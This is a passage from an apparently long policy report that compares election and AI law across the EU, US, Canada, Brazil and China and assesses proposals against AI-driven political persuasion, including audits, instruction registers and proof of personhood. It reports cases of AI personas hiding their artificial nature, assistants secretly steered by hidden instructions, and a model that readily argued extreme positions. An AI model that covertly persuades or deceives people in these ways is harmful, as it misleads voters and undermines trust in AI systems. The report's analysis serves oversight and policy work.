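These duties also do not cover small models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word fragments in the training text. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³, or 7% of the threshold. Yet when a reward model selected its replies, Llama 3.1 8B was at least as persuasive as an early version of GPT-4o.

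The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to elections and risks from deliberate manipulation of their services, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2024, it opened proceedings against TikTok over the platform's handling of risks to Romania's presidential election.

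The Commission only has to prove that the platform managed the risk inadequately, not that a fake persona changed anyone's vote. But the Act's risk duties don't make fake personas illegal, and they mainly concern material that spreads publicly, so they largely don't cover an agent that works through private messages.

### Political advertising in the EU

Since October 2025, an EU regulation has required paid political advertisements to disclose their sponsor, the election they concern and any use of targeting. Targeting people online with their personal data requires their explicit consent, and the data must come from them. The regulation bans profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions or religion. It also bars advertising firms from serving most non-EU sponsors in the three months before an election.

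The EU regulation's definition of political advertising includes a party's in-house messages, but most labelling duties fall on businesses that sell advertising services. A chatbot on a party's own website therefore probably needs no sponsor label under the regulation. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising in the EU before the rules took effect, which gives campaigns another reason to use their own channels.

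### How far US federal law reaches

The Federal Election Commission enforces US campaign finance law. In September 2024, it declined to write new rules on AI and confirmed that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever the technology. That ban mainly prohibits candidates and people acting for them from posing as their opponents, and bars anyone from posing as a campaign to raise money. Neither prohibition covers an AI agent that poses as an ordinary voter.

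Campaign finance law bans foreign nationals from spending money on US elections, so the Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* goes too far when it argues that the FEC's authority doesn't extend to foreign state actors. But in *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court read the ban as covering messages that expressly support or oppose a candidate, not arguments about issues. The ban probably wouldn't cover the Chinese personas that blamed data centres for high electricity bills.

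The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or organisation to register and label their material. It doesn't ban that work, and it doesn't apply to someone who works entirely from abroad. In February 2025, the attorney general told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under the Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

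Sanctions law is more useful against foreign operators. In the Russian bot farm case, the Justice Department seized two internet domains that the operators had used to create email addresses for their fake accounts. It relied on money-laundering law and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreign adversaries. The operation was vulnerable because it used American services, not because of what its personas had told people. The Act exempts "informational materials", so the government can't simply use it to ban foreign propaganda.

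US telephone law treats AI calls and AI texts differently. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act generally requires callers to get consent before using an artificial voice in a call to a mobile phone, and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Senders need consent for texts if they use an autodialler. But in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that equipment is an autodialler only if it uses a random or sequential number generator. Campaigns usually text numbers from voter files, so they can often avoid the consent requirement. The Act doesn't require them to disclose that an AI is writing the texts.

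Whether someone is punished for a deceptive AI call can depend on which law is applied. In January 2024, a political consultant arranged calls that used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to discourage New Hampshire Democrats from voting in the primary. The FCC fined him $6 million for disguising where the calls came from, but a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

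### State laws and the First Amendment

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is the best-known state disclosure rule. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law. Proving a violation requires evidence of intent, and a bot that hides what it is but makes accurate arguments may not violate it. The law was written for websites and apps, so it is unclear whether it covers ordinary text messages.

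More than two dozen states restrict deepfakes in elections. These laws mostly concern fake images, audio or video of real people, so they would not cover a text agent that invents a persona and argues for a candidate. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two such laws in California. The judge found that one, which prohibited certain deceptive election content, violated the First Amendment. The other, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts.

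The First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and that protection covers much false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected a general exception for lies. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it protected a woman's right to distribute anonymous leaflets. These decisions would make it hard to ban misleading political chatbots or require everyone who uses one to give their name.

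Governments can still impose some rules. The Supreme Court upheld sponsor disclosure for election advertising in *Citizens United* (2010), and it has said that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. A law requiring campaign bots to name their sponsor is therefore more likely to survive a court challenge than one that restricts bots based on whether their arguments are true. It is harder to predict how courts would rule on a law that only requires disclosing the use of AI.

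Even lies about how to vote can be hard to prosecute. Douglass Mackey posted fake notices in 2016 telling Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text. A jury convicted him of conspiracy, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy.

The Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But in a 1965 case about communist propaganda in the mail, it recognised that Americans have a right to receive foreign political material. A law that targets hidden foreign control is therefore more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than one that targets foreign opinions.

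The federal government has moved to limit state regulation. In January 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and The Regulatory Review's essay lists bot-disclosure laws among its potential targets. In March, the White House published a legislative framework that recommends against creating a new federal AI regulator. Neither step cancels a state law, which only Congress or the courts can do, but both could discourage states from passing new ones.

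### Canada, Brazil and China

Canadian election law requires political advertisements to name whoever authorised them. Online messages count as advertising only if they have, or would normally have, a placement cost, meaning a charge for advertising space or access to an audience. As Lin explains, a chatbot on a party's own website has no such cost, and neither does one that the party distributes by email or text. These chatbots therefore don't have to say who authorised them. The advertising rules apply only during the official pre-election and election periods.

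The party must report the cost of developing and running the chatbot during an election, and this cost counts towards its spending limit. The limit is unlikely to restrict the chatbot's use much, because a million conversations would cost $50,000 at the five cents of computing per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid.

Voters would also struggle to win compensation for a misleading answer. Lin contrasts them with a passenger who won a case against Air Canada after its chatbot gave him wrong information. He lost money, whereas the harm from a misinformed vote is hard to measure in money.

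Brazil regulates campaign chatbots more directly. In February 2024, its electoral court adopted rules that require campaigns to disclose their use of AI. Campaigns may use chatbots to communicate with voters, but a chatbot must not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. The rules also ban deepfakes, and a candidate whose campaign uses them can lose their registration or their seat. This threat could deter a domestic campaign more than a fine would, but it would do little to deter a foreign operator.

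Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services for its public to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that incites subversion. Since September 2025, it has also required visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content. These rules do more to protect the government from unwelcome persuasion than to protect users from manipulation. The 2023 measures don't cover systems that serve no one in China, so they don't restrict a company that runs personas only abroad.

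### Three cases

Suppose a foreign operator runs a persona posing as a local voter, a domestic campaign uses a texting bot that claims to be a volunteer, and a chatbot provider secretly biases its assistant towards one candidate.

| Case | Who could act | What they would have to prove | Where the law runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign persona, EU | National AI regulators, or the Commission against the platform | That an AI hid what it was, or that the platform managed the risk badly | The operator is abroad and can ignore a fine |
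| Foreign persona, US | Justice Department or Treasury | A link to a sanctioned body, or illegal election spending | Issue arguments by foreigners who are not under sanctions |
| Texting bot, EU | National AI regulators | That an AI wrote to people without revealing itself | A person reviews and sends each message |
| Texting bot, US | Officials in a few states | In California, an intent to deceive | No general federal duty to disclose |
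| Tilted assistant, EU | The Commission or national regulators | Manipulation and significant harm, or poor risk management | A changed vote may not count as harm |
| Tilted assistant, US | Federal Trade Commission, FEC or state attorneys general | False claims to customers, or secret coordination with a campaign | The First Amendment probably protects independent bias |

The EU has a clearer rule than the US on foreign personas, because a persona that hides its artificial nature breaks Article 50 of the AI Act whatever it argues. But a regulator would first have to find the operator and show that an AI wrote the messages. If the operator runs an open-weight model, no developer has records to hand over. Sanctions require less cooperation. The EU froze the assets of Moscow's Social Design Agency in 2023, although plans that later leaked suggest the firm kept working. The US has stronger investigative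 powers but may have no charge to bring if the persona discusses issues, avoids American services and has no link to a sanctioned body.

**The texting bot.** Evidence is much easier to get here because a voter can keep the messages and a regulator can ask the vendor for its logs. In the EU, Article 50 makes the vendor liable, and the campaign too if it built the bot itself. Data protection law also generally requires explicit consent to record voters' political views. The same bot could be legal in most of the United States, because a campaign that names its candidate but invents a human volunteer has not posed as an opponent, and it can text from a voter list without using an autodialler.

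Users of a politically tilted assistant already know they are talking to an AI, so the provider has met the basic duty in Article 50. The high-risk rules depend largely on the purpose a provider specifies, and this provider would not state its political aim. Consumer law might apply if the provider sold the assistant as neutral, because customers could have chosen it for that reason.

The Commission's power to demand information is probably its best tool. Since August 2026, it has been able to require documents from developers of general-purpose models and to test the models itself. This could reveal a hidden instruction or a change in training that an outside audit would miss. The Digital Services Act adds duties to assess and reduce risks if the assistant is part of a very large platform, as Grok is on X. These powers could establish that a provider biased its assistant, but the Commission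 would still need to identify a rule that this broke.

In the United States, a newspaper may favour a candidate, and a chatbot company would claim the same freedom. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which treats a platform's curation of posts as expression, supports that claim. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, and in May 2025, in a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to assume that it was. A company that made its chatbot favour a candidate at the campaign's request could be making an illegal corporate contribution, but the Federal Election Commission would have little to investigate if the company acted alone.

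Officials could also misuse a duty of neutrality. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general invoked consumer protection law to demand records from four AI companies, because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. A regulator that can punish a company for a secretly biased assistant could use the same power against a company whose assistant gives answers the government dislikes.

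## Which new rules have been proposed, and would they work?

No proposed rule would stop every persuasive agent. The most promising proposals would prevent sponsors from influencing an AI assistant's advice, require campaign chatbots to disclose their aims, and let auditors read the hidden instructions given to these systems. These rules would bind companies and campaigns that operate openly. Covert foreign operators who run their own models would escape nearly all of them, although platforms could make fake accounts more expensive to run.

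### Four responses from 2023

Burtell and Woodside considered four responses to AI persuasion: prohibiting it, making AI agents identify themselves, requiring them to be truthful, and using legal remedies such as liability. They concluded that none would be completely effective. That still holds, but later evidence has weakened the case for requiring identification and strengthened the case for requiring truthfulness.

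One objection to banning all AI persuasion is that almost anything can persuade. Thailand's government, for example, supports Thai restaurants abroad to improve opinions of the country. A ban would therefore outlaw much of AI or leave many loopholes. Governments could instead reserve the technology for trusted users, but one government would be unlikely to trust another.

Identifying a chatbot as AI has done little to reduce persuasion in open conversations. In the British experiment, a prominent AI label made no measurable difference to persuasion, but revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions halved its persuasive effect.

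Burtell and Woodside distinguish a narrow duty of truthfulness, to avoid falsehoods that a system could have recognised, from a broad duty that also rules out paltering, or misleading people with true statements. The conspiracy experiments have since strengthened the case for the narrow duty, because telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds. Most of the remaining effect came from paltering, which only the broad duty would cover. But enforcing the broad duty would require someone to judge what is misleading, which would give them a lot of power in politics.

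In 2023, Burtell and Woodside knew of no major liability case that had succeeded. A passenger has since won a case against Air Canada over its chatbot, but that passenger could measure the loss in money.

They also warned that anyone who steals a model, unlike someone who steals uranium or centrifuges, can copy it endlessly. Developers now publish capable models deliberately, so a rule that binds developers can't stop an operator who already has a copy from using it.

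The table shows which part of a campaign each of the main current proposals acts on.

| Proposal | What it acts on | Whom it would bind | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on optimising for influence | How persuasive the agent is | Developers and operators | Privately run models |
| Registers of chatbot instructions | Hidden aims | Parties and other campaigners | Covert campaigns |
| Independent audits | Hidden steering | Providers of assistants | Privately run models |
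| Separating advice from sponsorship | Paid steering | Providers and advertisers | A provider's own politics |
| Proof of personhood | Reach of fake accounts | Platforms and their users | Rented credentials |
| Customer checks | Access to hosted models | Developers and resellers | Real companies with hidden aims |
| Liability | Harm after it happens | Chatbot providers | Harm to voters |
| No payment for fake engagement | Income from fake audiences | Platforms and sellers of engagement | State-funded operators |
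| AI Influence Observatory | Detection of covert networks | Nobody directly | Private conversations |

### Limits on optimising for influence

The technologist Louis Rosenberg proposes the broadest restriction. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) describes the danger as a loop in which a system tries to influence someone, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and tries again. Rosenberg (2026) would ban AI agents from using such a loop to talk people into anything they haven't asked for help with. Even on request, he would allow it only for medical, health and educational purposes, case by case. *Like it or not, AI is learning how to influence you* also proposes denying agents any personal data that could help them sway people.

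In the *Science* study, conversation added about 3 to 4 points to the effect of a static message. By this rough measure, a campaign that the proposal limited to static AI-written messages would probably keep more than half of its persuasive effect. Removing personal data would reduce that effect by less than half a point, so privacy is a better reason for that part of the proposal.

Most good conversations also follow this loop. A maths tutor, for example, notices that a pupil is confused and tries another explanation. Rosenberg's rule distinguishes such cases by the agent's goal, which a regulator could often find in the system prompt or training records. But the rule would also outlaw a party's openly declared chatbot, even though the party's canvassers do the same thing on doorsteps. The rule would be unlikely to survive a First Amendment challenge in the United States.

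A narrower rule could stop developers from training models, or selecting their replies, based on how much they change people's political opinions. The rule would miss accidental gains in persuasiveness. For example, the gain between two versions of GPT-4o was larger than any the *Science* study achieved by selecting replies. Schroeder and colleagues want leading developers to submit their models to standardised persuasion "stress-tests", which could catch these gains before release.

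Tests could also check which positions a model will argue for. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on the most extreme topics, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without any attempt to bypass its safeguards. When limits are voluntary, an operator can choose the company whose models are most compliant. A common standard would remove that choice among hosted models, but users of open-weight models could still train the refusals away.

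### Registers of campaign chatbots and their instructions

In a policy brief for Canada, Lin proposes that every partisan chatbot continuously display, all year round, that it is an AI and who sponsors it. During regulated campaign periods, sponsors would also have to keep a written "instruction set" and give it to election officials on request. The instruction set would list what the chatbot may promote or oppose, which claims and topics are off limits, and its escalation rules. News organisations, academic researchers and voters acting for themselves would be exempt from the campaign-period rules.

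Part of the plan needs no new law. Elections Canada could announce that paying to put a chatbot on someone else's website, or paying a distributor for each conversation, counts as buying advertising, so the existing sponsorship rules would apply.

The instructions matter because a chatbot writes something different to every voter, while an ordinary advertising register stores a copy of each advertisement. Lin's records would go only to officials. A public register would also let journalists and rival parties read them, but it would expose campaign strategy.

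Rauchfleisch and Jungherr likewise want disclosures to be binding and auditable, because a sponsor can misdescribe its purpose. They think the EU's rules on political advertising, which require sponsors to explain how they target people, are a better model than the AI label.

A party could still file bland instructions, such as "inform voters about our housing policy", and train the model to persuade. Officials could catch some of this by comparing the filed instructions with a sample of conversations, but Lin's proposal doesn't require campaigns to keep the conversations.

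Disclosure would also put honest campaigns at a disadvantage to covert ones, since people who saw the chatbot's instructions judged the campaign more harshly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr worry that this could discourage governments from using chatbots to inform the public. Few voters would read a register, so it would probably harm honest campaigns less than an on-screen notice, but it would also do less to protect voters as they talk to the chatbot. Its main value would be to hold campaigns accountable for what they told their chatbots to do.

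### Mandatory independent audits

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, who ran the field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, are fairly optimistic about audits. They argue that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so outsiders can find it by comparing the chatbot's answers over time. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, and either would make the persuasion easier to detect. Steering users generally left or right would change answers on many subjects, which would give auditors more chances to detect it.

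*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) shows how an audit can be broader than a single list of questions. It compares chatbots across companies, languages and elections, and identifies the risks that they will produce propaganda on request and give ordinary users misinformation by default. It also notes that EU platform rules fit chatbots awkwardly, so a new duty might have to cover them explicitly.

But the assistant in the field experiment might have passed an outside audit of its behaviour, because it argued opposite sides to different users and rarely raised the subject. Salvi and colleagues suggest auditing system prompts as well. A prompt audit would have exposed the hidden instruction immediately, though it would not reveal a bias that came from training.

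Government auditors could use this access to press a company for more flattering answers, as Missouri's demand for chatbot records suggests. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by limiting auditors to the factual question of whether anyone instructed or trained the assistant to favour a side. Auditors would then not need to decide which answers are correct. Independent auditors would also be safer than officials, provided the company doesn't choose them.

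### Separating advice from sponsorship

Salvi and colleagues also suggest requiring companies to separate an assistant's recommendations from its commercial aims. Their shopping experiment included a rough test of this idea. The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 34 percentage points lower when the chatbot described every book neutrally than when it promoted the sponsored ones. That is about six times the reduction that labels and a warning achieved.

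The experiment also shows why banning false claims would not be enough. The persuasive chatbots made outright false claims only 3 percentage points more often about sponsored books than about other books, but used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often. Burtell and Woodside note that US regulators ignore vague boasts like "this is the best product ever", presumably because customers recognise them as sales talk. They warn that people may take the same boast more seriously from an assistant they trust.

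A list of forbidden techniques would be hard to write, because the best predictor of people's choices was the caveats the chatbot added about unsponsored books, and caveats are often good advice. A separation rule avoids this problem by keeping the sponsor's wishes out of the model's instructions.

Rosenberg would go further and ban conversational advertising, or at least make agents say when they are speaking for a sponsor. Companies can object that advertising pays for free assistants, but they could still sell advertisements beside the answer.

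In politics, separation would stop a candidate from buying favourable answers. Audits are the better tool against a provider promoting its own views, which separation would not prevent because no sponsor is involved.

### Proof of personhood

These rules do little about covert personas on social media. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, proposes "verified-yet-anonymous" credentials. An issuer would check that someone is a real, unique person and give them a cryptographic credential that proves this to platforms without revealing their name. Platforms would require the credential only for "high-reach interactions", so people could still post to a small audience without one. The *Science* article by Schroeder and colleagues adds periodic rechecks to limit hijacking, and small subscription fees.

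The case for these credentials is based on reasoning about costs, not on a trial. If people rented out their credentials for $5 a month, an operator with 10,000 accounts would pay $50,000 a month, which would stop a lone activist but not an intelligence service. A hostile government could also issue credentials to people who don't exist. Platforms could refuse that government's credentials, but that would also shut out its real citizens, including dissidents.

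Schroeder and colleagues concede that such checks are not a complete solution and are meant only to make mass manipulation more expensive. That is a reasonable goal for swarms, which need many accounts. The checks would hardly affect an operation like the MEK's, which needed to impersonate only one activist in private messages.

Anonymity also depends on the issuer. If the issuer keeps a record linking people to their credentials, a government could demand that record, and dissidents would be safer without the scheme. This risk and the exclusion of people without formal ID would both get worse if platforms required credentials for ordinary participation, not just for posts with a large audience.

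### Checks on customers

Lawmakers could also require AI developers to check who their customers are, as banks do. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would require cloud-computing companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal was aimed at cyberattacks and the training of powerful models, not persuasion.

Such checks would have made some documented operations harder, including the one in Bangladesh that rotated through 29 Claude accounts. But the French advertising agency and the Istanbul technology company behind two others could have shown genuine company papers, which wouldn't have revealed what they were planning.

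A universal identity check would also make dissidents reveal who they are to a company that holds their private conversations. Developers could avoid most of this problem by checking only resellers and customers who generate text in bulk. Even then, strict checks might push more operators towards open-weight models, where developers can't see them.

### Liability for harm

A New Jersey bill, A5607, would treat chatbots as consumer products. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that a provider could be liable for injuring a user even if it took all reasonable care or did not supply the chatbot to the user directly. The bill would also restrict the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling. It is based on a model bill written by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. A5607 was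 still in committee in mid-November 2026.

Liability appeals to its supporters partly because lawmakers don't have to predict every harmful technique. Companies would have a financial reason to find and fix problems themselves. Burtell and Woodside expected a workable liability system to make companies much more hesitant to release untruthful persuasive agents.

The bill's liability rules work best when someone can point to an injury, such as money lost to a scam. Misled voters usually can't, so the bill's limits on profiling may matter more for political persuasion.

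Strict liability could also make companies avoid politics altogether. Whatever the reason, Google's switch from written election answers to links shows that a cautious product can leave voters worse informed. A narrower law could cover only specific errors, such as giving the wrong election date.

State legislators have so far concentrated on other dangers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the twelve companion-bot laws states have passed focus on AI disclosure, children's safety, users in crisis and bots that pose as licensed professionals. A companion bot that casually campaigns for a candidate could comply with all of these requirements.

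McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to word state safety laws to exempt some of their key products. A law on persuasion could fail in the same way if its definitions left out the general assistants that most people use.

### No payment for fake engagement

Schroeder and colleagues propose rules to make manipulation less profitable. Platforms would pay nothing for content spread by malicious AI swarms, ignore fake engagement when ranking posts and sharing revenue, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. The rules would also cover political parties, officeholders and their contractors, since domestic politicians are often major sources of misleading material. Platforms that refused to comply could lose access to advertising markets or app stores.

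Companies already sell fake engagement. Marcus and colleagues point to Doublespeed, a company backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which advertises a way to control thousands of social media accounts and make their activity look human. Such services, like the artificial views on the Malaysian election platform, would be worth less if social networks discounted fake engagement.

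A government that runs an operation for political reasons doesn't need advertising revenue, so the payment rules would have little effect on it. Its reach would still fall if platforms ignored fake engagement in their rankings. The harder problem is that platforms earn more when their audiences look larger, so Schroeder and colleagues want outside audits rather than promises from the platforms. Honest creators would also need a quick appeal, because a mistaken flag could cost them their income.

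### The AI Influence Observatory and other defences against swarms

The AI Influence Observatory would be a network of academic groups, non-profits and international bodies that agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports of covert campaigns. It would combine platform data with journalism and tips from whistleblowers. Schroeder and colleagues suggest an impartial international investigation for serious incidents that cross borders. Regulators could use the reports to justify fines or sanctions.

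Outside tips led Anthropic to two operations, which suggests that this could work. But the Observatory's usefulness would depend on its data, so its supporters also want laws that give vetted researchers free access to the data platforms hold.

It is less clear who would control it. Marcus and colleagues insist that it must not be a government "Ministry of Truth" and should judge only whether a crowd is secretly coordinated, not whether what the crowd says is right. Yet the *Science* article expresses hope that governments will launch it. Governments could pay for it without running it, but a new government could cut the money, just as the United States cut back its own monitoring in 2025.

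Exposing an operation can also help its operators. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that some may welcome exposure because it makes people distrust everything they read. When an operation has reached few people, the Observatory could reduce this risk by reporting that.

The swarm researchers propose several other defences:

- **Constant monitoring.** Platforms would look for suspicious coordination all the time, under public audit, instead of removing accounts in occasional waves. They would also promptly disclose which accounts they had flagged.
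- **Simulated attacks.** Researchers would release test swarms into an artificial social network to see which defences fail. The results would depend on how closely simulated users resemble real ones.
- **"AI shields".** Users could choose to label or hide posts that probably come from a swarm. Operators could try to corrupt the system by reporting their opponents.
- **Defensive agents.** Clearly labelled AI accounts would answer confirmed manipulation with accurate information.

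Wrongly flagging real people is the main danger of monitoring and shields. In the earlier worked example, only 31% of the accounts flagged by a fairly good detector were fake, so publishing the list would accuse more than twice as many real people as fake accounts. A platform should therefore confirm a network by other means before naming anyone.

Schroeder and colleagues say defensive agents may be the most dangerous of these ideas, because a government could use them to drown out its critics. They would allow such agents only with independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as manipulation. Even a well-run programme would add more machine-written political messages to platforms that already have too many.

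### Defining manipulation

A rule against manipulation needs a definition that a regulator can apply. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) collect definitions of AI persuasion and deception that range from any change in users' beliefs to the systematic creation of false ones. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds that definitions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each is hard to measure.

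Covertness is probably the easiest feature of manipulation to turn into a rule, because an investigator can check whether a chatbot concealed its sponsor or was instructed to hide its aim. Proving harm requires evidence of what would have happened without the chatbot, and proving intent is difficult when a model became more persuasive by accident. These difficulties favour rules against specific acts of concealment over a general ban on manipulation. Such rules also give officials less room to punish arguments they dislike, but they miss open manipulation, such as an agent that declares its aim and then frightens people with selective facts.

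### What a broad ban would lose

Persuasive AI can also leave people better informed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Simon mentions studies in which chatbots reduced worries about the HPV vaccine and increased support for action on climate change. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) treats persuasive AI as a possible tool for public communication and sets out how to study it.

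Rosenberg's exceptions would protect some of these uses, such as a vaccine chatbot that patients choose to consult. They might not protect a chatbot that challenges someone's belief that an election was stolen, unless that counts as education. Schroeder and colleagues, who are among the most worried about AI swarms, also want to allow openly disclosed AI that helps people take part in politics despite a language barrier or lack of time.

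Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, finds it encouraging that models persuade best with facts and evidence. He considers the possibility that each side will search for, distort or invent facts to feed its models, but doubts that facts will become worthless. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o promoted false theories well until the researchers told it to be accurate, which gives some support to both views. A rule that rewards accuracy would therefore keep more of the benefit than a rule against persuasion would.

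### The case for waiting

Some researchers think the danger is too uncertain to justify new restrictions. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections and that traditional sources of influence mattered more in 2024. Calvet-Bademunt, of the research group The Future of Free Speech, cites the Alan Turing Institute, which found no significant evidence that AI changed election results in Britain, France, the wider EU or the United States. He also cites an analysis of 78 uses of AI in elections, half of which were not deceptive. The deceptive ones mostly reached people already inclined to believe them.

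*Excessive Regulations Are More Concerning than AI-Generated Misinformation*, from the US think tank R Street, argues that limiting speech would deepen distrust of government and the media and strengthen people who spread lies. R Street would rather encourage voters to be sceptical and check several sources.

The field experiment adds to this case, since an urgent ban on stealth persuasion looks hard to justify if eight weeks of it barely move opinions.

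However, much of the election evidence concerns AI-generated content in 2024, not assistants that people consult before voting. More people now use assistants this way, and the field experiment did not test what happens when a voter asks one about an unfamiliar judge. Researchers also cannot detect effects in private conversations they cannot observe. If companies hold most of the evidence, waiting for proof of harm could mean waiting indefinitely.

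These doubts are a good argument against restricting what chatbots may say, but a weaker one against requiring companies to keep records, allow audits and share data with researchers. These requirements cost money and carry privacy risks, but they don't stop anyone from making an argument, and they would produce much of the evidence that sceptics rightly ask for.
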